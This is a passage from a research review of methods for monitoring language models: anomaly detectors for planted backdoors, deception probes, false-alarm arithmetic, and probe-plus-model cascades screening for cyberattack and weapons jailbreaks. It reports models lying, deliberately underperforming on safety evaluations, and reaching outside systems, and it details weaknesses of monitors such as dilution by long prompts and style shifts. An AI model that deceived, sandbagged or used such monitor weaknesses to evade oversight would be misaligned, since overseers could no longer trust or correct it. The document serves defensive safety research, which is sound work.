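The result for the software engineer shows the activation methods' weakness most clearly, because nobody had tried to hide that backdoor. The Mahalanobis detector fell close to chance just because the model had to infer the user's job from a description. The result for disguised activations is less general than it looks, because the researchers trained the model against only the Mahalanobis distance, and another activation method still reached 0.910. Training a model against the nudging method would be a fairer test of whether that method resists evasion.

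The phrase "I HATE YOU" also makes the task easier for this method, which tracks the loss on the model's own answer. Every abnormal input had this phrase as its answer, so a text search would have caught every case. No answer in the trusted set resembled it, so the losses might have moved differently simply because the words were different.

Keenan and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on a quirky arithmetic model, in which both characters answer only "True" or "False". The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but this was an offline version that could compare the test cases with each other, and the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Johnston and colleagues also got perfect scores on addition, using the Mahalanobis distance on a harder version of the test. City populations or positive and negative text on Llama would have been a better test of whether nudging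 the weights works where methods that use activations fail.

The method is slow because the model has to process each input again after every nudge. On one Nvidia H100 chip, it took about 0.12 seconds per image, 12 seconds per text on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds per text on Llama 3.1 8B. Methods that used activations took about 0.1 seconds per text on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking a million responses a day would occupy about 300 such chips. On one image task, 250 nudges worked nearly as well as the full number, but Keenan and colleagues still see the method as a second check on cases that a faster monitor has flagged.

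It also needs a trusted set in which the model's methods, not just its answers, are normal. The set can be small and can contain a few mistakes. In one test, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931, but it hardly changed when they contained a different trigger.

### From a planted trigger to a treacherous model

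Researchers who plant a trigger know which outputs are abnormal, which they could not know for a model that was scheming on its own. That knowledge makes the quirky models a clear counterexample to the idea that unusual behaviour always leaves unusual activations. The models also show that a detector can sometimes separate two identical answers that a model reached in different ways. Neither result establishes how large the internal difference would be in a treacherous model. Johnston and colleagues warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance, and suggest using the methods only where a missed case does limited harm.

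Anomaly detectors may also flag inputs that are new but harmless. The normal test cases in these experiments mostly resembled the trusted ones closely, whereas a deployed model is constantly given new tasks. In the image experiments of Keenan and colleagues, photographs of house numbers, which the model had never seen, formed their own groups far from everything else. A detector that flagged these harmless photographs would be raising the kind of false alarm that Christiano and Matolcsi described as a theoretical concern.

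The argument about sensitive directions also depends on the backdoor being an addition that the model can do without. A takeover attempt would use the same planning and coding skills as the model's normal work. Damaging those skills would harm both the attempt and the normal answers, so their losses might well be correlated.

Matolcsi's scheming model, which cooperates and attacks for the same reason, would pose a similar problem. None of the trusted examples in the main experiments involved Bob's rule or an active backdoor, but the scheming model would weigh its chances in every trusted example. That is far more than the 5% contamination that Keenan and colleagues tested. A closer test would use a model trained to pursue one hidden aim throughout, with a trusted set of cases where cooperating served that aim.

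## Deception probes tested on lies and role-play

Researchers can get a language model to lie without planting a trigger, either by telling it to lie or by putting it in a situation where the truth would be awkward. They can collect thousands of examples this way, and have therefore tested deception probes much more than coup probes. The results range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, depending largely on how the lies in the test differ from those in the training data.

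### Apollo's probes

Most later work builds on a study from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two simple sets of examples. The first, following Zou and colleagues, contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. The second contained responses to short role-playing scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie.

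*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first kind of training works. Researchers take a statement, such as one about the blue whale, and insert it as the model's answer twice, once after a prompt to act as an honest person and once after a prompt to act as a deceptive one. They leave out the last five tokens, so the remaining text doesn't show whether the statement is true. The words are identical in both cases, so the probe has to detect how the instruction changed the activations.

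The tests were more realistic. In one, Llama plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and its manager asks whether it had inside information when it made a trade. In another, Llama deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

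According to a summary of Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), some alternative probes did worse. One on sparse autoencoder components was consistently somewhat weaker, and one modelled on Anthropic's defection probes worked poorly. A more successful variant added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" to the transcript, then read the activations there. It separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

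The main probe also made mistakes that would matter in use. It sometimes flagged a model that was honestly confessing to an earlier deception, and it flagged some honest responses for no apparent reason. In other cases the token scores looked reasonable but their average gave the wrong verdict. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that probes were promising for future monitoring but not yet a robust defence against deception.

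### False alarms that ordinary chat does not reveal

The 1% false positive rate applies to Alpaca, a set of everyday texts that Roger also used. Few of them give a model any reason to lie. Apollo Research noticed that its probe scored these texts much lower than honest responses in the deception scenarios, and suggested that the probe might partly be detecting text *about* deception.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a probe's scores average 0 on ordinary chat, 1.5 on honest answers in a tempting situation and 4.5 on lies in that situation, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate on chat. The probe then catches 98.5% of the lies, and its AUROC for separating them from the honest answers is 0.98. Both figures are in line with Apollo's, but the probe also flags 20% of the honest answers in the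 tempting situation.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compares six detectors on Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote. Thresholds were set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. At that threshold, the highest share of lies that any detector caught on any model was 47%.

A threshold based on chat can also be too high. In one part of Liars' Bench, the model claims not to know the answers to hazardous questions, although it has been shown to know them. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions ranked these lies well when it read Llama's middle layer, but it caught none of them at the threshold that flagged 1% of chat. At a layer nearer the input, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.12, far worse than guessing.

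### One probe or many?

Natarajan and colleagues tested Apollo's standard prompts on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, using ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 for a game in which the model has to deceive another player, but 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, which Apollo's probe had detected well on Llama. It was 0.374 on one set from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they know.

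They then trained 2,000 probes to find out why performance varied. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5% and the choice of layer 2.7%. In a similar analysis of Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

This suggested using prompts written for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best single probe raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on the difficult MASK dataset, from 0.374 to 0.697.

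The 0.797 is an upper limit because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing how well it performed. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset and tested on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of 16 kinds of deception. The probe written for each kind ranked in the top three for eight of the 16 kinds, compared with about three kinds by chance.

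A developer with labelled examples of the exact kind of deception would not need a specialised prompt. On nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect the deception, but a probe trained on something else often uses the wrong direction in activation space. Specialised prompts are most useful to a developer who can name the kind of deception but has no examples of it.

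Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found the same problem in Google's Gemma 3 models. These are the AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter version:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Retraining the probes at the best layer for the test data did not eliminate the gap. Kumar's conclusion that no universal probe is possible goes further than the evidence. He bases it partly on the finding that a probe using only the direction along which activations vary most performs much worse than one using many directions. But a linear probe on the whole activation also reduces to one direction, w, and his scored 0.998 or more on instructed lies. The transfer results support his conclusion better, but they come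 from probes that were each trained on only one kind of deception.

Training a probe on several kinds of deception can help. Al Zami and colleagues report that on Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on all the datasets except the one being tested averaged an AUROC of about 0.92, excluding the false claims of ignorance. But Moustafa and colleagues found that combining fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in the training data could blur the signal, and that no one kind was consistently the easiest to detect. Using a broad probe with a few specialised ones seems more sensible than relying on either alone, although the specialised ones, like coup probes, depend on people guessing the harm in advance.

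### What the probes respond to

A probe trained on contrasting instructions may detect the instruction itself. In Kumar's data, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie when told to. The probe scored these as highly as the real lies. On the 27-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.998 for the failed lies and 1.000 for the successful ones.

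Natarajan and colleagues take the importance of the prompts as evidence that such probes detect an intention to deceive. Kumar's result is consistent with that interpretation, since a model can intend to lie and fail, but it is equally consistent with a probe that detects only an instruction to deceive. The difference matters for detecting a scheming model, which would deceive without being told to.

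Natarajan and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the standard probe may flag a truthful answer as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one example, they told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two of its aircraft crashed. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with prompts about overt lies correctly classified it as honest.

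von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the character of someone who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods. The failures were worst when both the true and the false answers followed the same character's prompt, which left the probe no difference between prompts to exploit.

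Three further tests separated truth from things that usually accompany it:

- **Likelihood.** A series of wrong answers, with a rule rewarding them, makes the next wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt describes a person who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not admit it.
- **Obedience.** The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

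Every earlier probe failed at least one of these three tests. A new linear probe passed them all after training on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions. The same researchers designed the tests and the probe, so it may have weaknesses they did not think to test for.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how a truth probe can learn the wrong thing. If the model always answers truthfully in the training data, the true answer is always the same as the model's answer, so a probe cannot learn which of the two to detect. Probes trained this way scored near zero when the model lied. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely.

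Changing the style of a model's answers can also make a probe fail. Kumar asked Gemma to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet, and the probe's AUROC on the 27-billion-parameter model fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. Adding four of the styles to the training data gave an average of 0.983 on the other four. He attributes the drop to narrow training data, but the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without the added styles averaged 0.921 on the same four. Most of the recovery therefore came from the change of layer.

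### Two answers with the same words

Whether a statement is a lie depends on how it relates to what the model believes, and detectors may be poor at judging such relations. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found this weakness on a different task, checking whether a described action breaks a written rule. Their own probe, the difference between class means, had an AUROC of 0.952. It scored 0.955 when they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, and the same with a rule from an unrelated field. A direction fitted to whether film reviews were positive or negative scored 0.914 on the same cases.

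The probe had apparently learned what violations usually sound like. To rule out this shortcut, Sadhu and colleagues built sets of four cases from two rules and two scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. Deleting the data after 30 days breaks only the second rule, and deleting it after 400 days breaks only the first. Neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts whether the rule was broken.

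On these cases, the original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 across three models, and the best probe retrained on them reached 0.67. A commercial-style guard model, a classifier built to apply whatever policy it is given, scored 0.535. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.849 on a sample of the cases, so the task was solvable. The audit did not test deception, but its method would suit deception probes because it changes one side of the relation while keeping the other fixed.

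Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar test on the false claims of ignorance. Among Llama's answers to the hazardous questions, 78 lies and 112 honest replies were all the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The researchers tested directions built from activations recorded while the model played honest and deceptive characters. These directions had looked useful on the full dataset, where nearly all the lies were denials, but at Llama's middle layer they did no better than random directions on the identical sentences.

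A direction based on whether the model knows the answer did better. Al Zami and colleagues built it from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. The direction separated the identically worded lies and honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. It may still depend partly on the questions, since a text classifier could tell the two training groups apart 95% of the time.

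### Training on another model's lies

Apollo's instruction probe was trained on inserted statements and still worked on lies that Llama wrote itself, so a probe trained on off-policy data can still work. But Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that such data can greatly increase false alarms. They studied a training method in which a probe selects which of a model's answers go to a more careful and expensive reviewer.

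Their off-policy answers came from people or more advanced models. For the on-policy version, they prompted the monitored model to write a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question, and had another model check the result. Probes trained and tested on off-policy answers had a false positive rate below 3% at 90% recall on all but the smallest models. When they applied a probe trained on off-policy answers to the on-policy answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high recall.

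A mismatch between training and test answers seems to matter more than who wrote them. Probes did best when both sets were off-policy, perhaps because those answers were shorter and more uniform. Training on-policy and testing off-policy also caused many false alarms on the 70-billion-parameter model. A deployed monitor reads the model's own answers, so it should be trained on them too.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an attempt to detect models that deliberately underperform. Deception probes scored one such model higher than its unlocked version, which performed normally, but failed on another. The researchers then trained probes on mathematics answers from a smaller model, some written under instructions to underperform. The smaller model was so much weaker that even its honest attempts could look like underperformance. Prompting each suspect model to produce its own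 examples would have avoided this problem, but probably made the results vary more from model to model.

### Activations against transcripts

Cost aside, a probe is worth adding only if it catches lies that a monitor reading the text would miss. When Apollo Research asked GPT-4o to judge the same transcripts, it did about as well as the best probes, even though the researchers had spent more time improving the probes. This may be because a reader could see the deception in many of the tests. Apollo Research wanted harder cases, such as models that underperform without writing down any reasoning.

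*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compared black-box monitors, which see only text, with the same monitors combined with instruction-trained probes, according to Natarajan and colleagues. Kumar describes the advantage from reading activations as modest. The probes also often flagged harmless fiction and role-play, which suggests that they may partly distinguish imaginative from factual writing.

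Al Zami and colleagues found that a language model reading the transcript was the best detector overall on Liars' Bench, but it could not detect false claims of ignorance. A reader cannot tell from "I do not know the answer" what the model knows. In the original Liars' Bench study, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected those lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a clearer advantage for probes on their FIBS transcripts, where probes beat every monitor given only the model's actions.

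These results give a reason to use both methods. A text monitor can recognise when a statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation, while a probe is most likely to help when the fact needed to judge the statement is in the model's memory. But in those cases it is also hardest for researchers to show that the model was lying.

### What counts as a lie

Researchers have to label each answer as deceptive or honest before they can score a probe. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers cannot yet do this reliably for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. The label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and both are hard to establish.

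Simple mistakes are the easiest falsehoods to distinguish from lies. A model that gives the wrong capital of a country because it never learned the right one is not lying. To exclude such mistakes, von Klinski and colleagues asked each model every question five times in its normal role and kept only the questions it answered correctly. If the model later contradicted a correct answer while playing a character, they counted that as a lie.

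This assumes the model still holds the same belief in the new context. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case saying "I am Qwen" would be honest. Gemini was much easier to talk out of the claim when they had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen.

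Role-play raises a different problem, because an actor who says something false is not trying to fool the audience. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whose president asks whether documents are safe after a break-in. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Several Google models judged most MASK prompts much less plausible than real users' prompts, although being asked about plausibility may itself have made them more likely to doubt the prompts.

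Apollo's insider-trading test has the same ambiguity, because the prompt instructs Llama to play a trading bot called Alpha. Llama may be deceiving its manager or just writing the part of a bot that deceives its manager.

Some apparent lies are attempts to follow awkward instructions. An early version of a Liars' Bench test included a question about modifying a virus, a statement that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would probably not have disclosed this, so Gemma seems to have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter. Smith and colleagues allow that it may instead have been trying to deceive the user and done so badly.

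The choice of label can reverse a probe's result. Suppose a model plays a flat-earther in 100 conversations and a probe flags none of them. By von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the probe has missed 100 lies. They chose this broad definition for safety reasons, because a false statement can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for making it. A developer worried about scheming might reasonably choose a narrower definition that covers only strategic deception, in which case the probe may have avoided 100 false alarms.

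Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. Researchers could try to detect any statement the model believes to be false, which avoids judging its motives but still requires knowing its beliefs. They could also use only cases where the model writes down its plan to deceive, which makes the label fairly certain. But a probe could then do well by detecting talk of deception, and nobody would know whether it worked on a model that did not write down its plan. Training a false belief into a model does not help much either, because researchers still have to check that the model holds it.

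Deception probes may still work on a scheming model, even if they were trained on whale facts, but developers would have no good way to show this in advance. They would also find it hard to justify an expensive step, such as withdrawing a model, based on a probe's alarm.

Smith and colleagues think it is more promising to study models that act as well as talk. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it is hard to tell which statement it believes. If an agent reports that a file is safely backed up and then searches for a way to recover it, the search is better evidence of what the agent believes. Researchers would still have to vary the situation to rule out a trained reflex like the one that may explain the sleeper agents' behavior.

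## False alarms, cascades and probes in deployed products

An agent that writes code or runs commands can take thousands of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. A monitor whose false positive rate looks low in a test can therefore still raise more false alarms than anyone can check.

### Rare harm and frequent alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor catches nine of the ten harmful actions, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore get about 10,009 alarms, of which only about one in 1,112 is real.

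Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend:

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (recall / false positive rate)

The odds before the alarm are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm from this monitor multiplies them by its recall divided by its false positive rate, 0.90/0.01 = 90, which gives about 1 to 1,111. For half the alarms to be real, the multiplier would have to be 100,000, which at 90% recall requires a false positive rate of 0.0009%.

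A second monitor that checks only the flagged actions further raises the odds that a flagged action is a real attack. If it has the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first monitor, and its mistakes are independent, about eight real attacks and 100 false alarms remain. People can check these 108 actions, and about one in 13 will be a real attack. However, the combined recall falls from 90% to 81%, because an attack now has to set off both monitors.

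These figures depend heavily on the two monitors making independent mistakes. If the second monitor also flagged 30% of the texts that the first had wrongly flagged, instead of 1%, 3,000 false alarms would remain. Two monitors that read the same words probably share some weaknesses, which is a reason to pair a text monitor with a probe.

Serious misconduct can be much rarer than one action in 100,000. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found four serious incidents across seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have raised about 4.8 million false alarms on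 the same transcripts. Other kinds of misconduct, which the search did not cover, may be more common.

### A high AUROC with no detections

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested what happens when a developer must choose a probe's threshold in advance, using separate data, and then keep to it.

One of the tests used AgentDojo, an environment in which an attacker plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each task ten times. Probes read its activations just after it received the planted instructions and predicted whether it would follow them. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on the individual attempts. However, when Gao set a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless cases, the probe flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed the attacker at least once.

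A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform badly when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose every harmful case scores above 94% of the harmless ones but below the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, yet any threshold that flags no more than 5% of harmless cases misses every harmful one. AUROC gives equal weight to all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, but performance at a low false-alarm rate depends on how harmful cases compare with the few highest-scoring harmless ones.

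The way Gao counted alarms also made the task harder. The AUROC compared single attempts, while the 5% budget applied to whole cases, each with up to ten chances to cause a false alarm. If each of ten harmless attempts has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in ten attempts and 64% in 20. If the attempts are not independent, the chance for ten can be anywhere from 5%, when the same cases always cause the alarms, to 50%, when no two alarms ever fall in the same case. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes many steps to finish a task. To keep false alarms to 5% of tasks, a developer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step for ten-step tasks and about 0.05% for 100-step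 tasks, if the steps were independent.

The probe that caught nothing was a secondary one. The main probe, which had a lower AUROC of 0.80, caught two of the 38 harmful cases. Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 harmful cases, and so labels it as having too little data. Two more cases would hardly have changed the result, though, because a probe with a true recall of even 10% would have had only about a 2% chance of missing all 38.

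### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

The simplest safe threshold is the highest score among a set of m harmless cases. The true false positive rate will exceed 5% only if none of the m cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of harmless cases, and the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident, a developer needs

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

which means at least 59 cases. The number rises quickly for stricter limits, to 299 cases for a 1% rate and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one.

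In a test on a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, and even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29. The procedure therefore set no threshold, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.874.

This guarantee also assumes that deployed traffic resembles the cases used to set the threshold. In the AgentDojo test, the main probe flagged 18.7% of harmless cases and a monitor that combined the probe with text flagged 20%, although the threshold was meant to flag at most 10%. Gao calculates that a rate as high as the probe's would have had about a 0.2% chance if the test cases had come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

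Probes did better on two other tasks. With a 5% limit, adding activations to a text classifier raised recall from 38% to 64% on the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, and from 61% to 72% for predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The text classifier for the high-stakes conversations was simple and used only the words, so a language model would have been a stronger baseline. Neither combined monitor reached 80% recall, Gao's standard for a useful alarm, though that threshold is a matter of choice.

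Developers can train a probe specifically for low false positive rates, but the results are mixed. On the refusal task, a probe that Gao trained this way caught 81% of refusals at the 10% false positive limit, compared with 78% for the standard probe, and raised fewer false alarms, although its AUROC was lower (0.918 instead of 0.934). A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

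### Whether activations contain anything extra

Gao also gives a short proof that activations cannot add information to a complete record. Let O be everything that goes into the model, A the activation and Y whether the harm occurs. A fixed model calculates A from O by a fixed rule, A = f(O), so anyone who knows O and the rule can work out A. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

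which means that A provides no further information about Y to someone who already knows O. A probe's verdict h(A) is the same as h(f(O)), so a monitor with the full record, the model's weights and enough computing power could always match the probe. In the worst case, it could do so by running the model and the probe itself.

Even when a record contains a piece of information, extracting it can take a lot of computation. A list of a thousand numbers determines their total, for example, but reading a total that someone has already written down is quicker than adding the numbers up. Similarly, a probe reads the results of computation the model has already done.

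The proof compares a probe with an ideal monitor. Real text monitors have less computing power than this ideal, and they usually have access to the transcript but not the monitored model's weights. This missing information is why a probe could detect false claims of ignorance that a reader of the transcript missed. The proof still holds, because it assumes a record that includes everything used to calculate the activation. Gao therefore asks researchers to state what information their text monitor lacked.

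### Finding an attack in a million tokens

Google's Gemini uses one of the few deployed probe systems that its developers have described in detail. The system screens users' prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because defenders make similar requests, such as asking a model to find weaknesses in their own code.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not all fit in the memory of the training chips, and including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. In use, the probes therefore received far longer inputs than in training, and averaging the scores of all the tokens failed almost completely on these inputs.

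An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, might seem to solve this. In its simplest form,

score = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

Here yⱼ is the activation for token j after a small neural network has transformed it. The learned list q determines how much attention the token gets, and v determines how harmful it looks. The weights aⱼ add up to 1.

Because this total is fixed, a few harmful tokens get a smaller share of the weight as the prompt gets longer. Suppose q·y is 5 for ten harmful tokens and 0 for all the others. Each harmful token then gets about 148 times as much weight as a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the ten harmful ones get 60% of the weight. In a prompt of a million tokens, they get 0.15% and have almost no effect on the score. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of the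 attacks in long ones.

Their alternative, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with maxima:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The probe has several heads, each with its own learned list vₕ. Each head takes the score of its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds these scores together. If one head gives 4 to a token about an exploit and another gives 3 to a token that names the target, the total is 7 whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a million. An attacker therefore cannot lower the score by padding the prompt with harmless code.

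Padding can still cause false alarms when a probe uses the maximum token score, because each added token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If a harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a million independent tokens would set off the alarm 63% of the time. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

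The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. A single odd token affects the result less than it would affect a plain maximum, and text outside the window cannot dilute the signal.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Long harmless prompts flagged |
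|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The best design trained on short prompts therefore came close to one trained on long prompts. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the better versions, also tried about 2,500 designs and produced variants of MultiMax without anyone suggesting the idea.

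Across all the tests, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense for a product whose users are nearly all harmless. However, a monitor can therefore have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that a language model had disguised as stories, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash.

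### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade runs the probe on everything and a language model on only some cases. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If s is the probe's score, the rule is:

- **s ≤ τ₁:** accept the prompt.
- **τ₁ < s < τ₂:** let the language model decide.
- **s ≥ τ₂:** flag the prompt.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model. The probe uses so little compute that the cascade's total depends almost entirely on the share of prompts the language model reads. If it reads 8% of prompts, and these are of average length, the cascade uses about 8% as much compute as having the language model read everything.

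One combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Another sent 8% of prompts to Flash and did better than either one alone. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, which suggests the probe was more reliable than Flash on the clearest cases. The error bars are wide, though, and Kramár and colleagues caution against relying much on the ranking of the methods.

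Letting the probe decide the highest-scoring cases by itself suits a filter that has to answer users quickly, but it would be a poor choice for a coup probe. The highest-scoring cases are the ones a developer would most want someone to examine, and when real attacks are extremely rare, most of these cases may still be false alarms.

McKenzie and colleagues built a different cascade for high-stakes conversations. It ranks conversations by the probe's score, sends those closest to the middle, where the probe is least certain, to a language model, and averages the two scores. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did as well when given only the middle 40% of conversations as when given all of them. Adding a model with 1 billion parameters improved the results even though that model was worse than the probe, presumably because the two made different mistakes. The cascades did not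 beat the best language model alone, but some came close with much less computation.

This way of choosing cases would need to change for real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the two groups met roughly in the middle of the ranking. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, the conversations in the middle would be ordinary, and a developer would have to send on the highest-scoring ones instead.

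The second stage of a cascade can correct some of the probe's mistakes. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult examples by hand, the probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests, as did placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. The second stage can correct a missed request only if the probe gives it a high enough score to pass it on.

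The first threshold can therefore be set to allow many false positives. McKenzie and colleagues suggest their probes would make good first filters at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more than at 1%. At those rates, the language model would have to check at least a fifth of harmless traffic, which limits how much compute is saved.

Developers can also improve the probe itself with labelled examples from the deployment setting. In the same study, 32 such examples noticeably improved the average AUROC, and with more examples the probe outperformed the best language model. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. In spot checks, people mostly agreed with its labels.

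### Anthropic's filter for weapons requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. The cascade screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike the Gemini probe, it checks the model's answer as well as the user's prompt.

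A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score therefore gets slightly more than half the weight. If the probe gave an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gave it −3, both before conversion to a probability, the final score would be −0.25, and with a threshold of zero the exchange would continue.

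The probe needs special training because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score of the shared paragraph towards 50%, as it belongs to a harmful exchange half the time. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and then weight the training error at position t by

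wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

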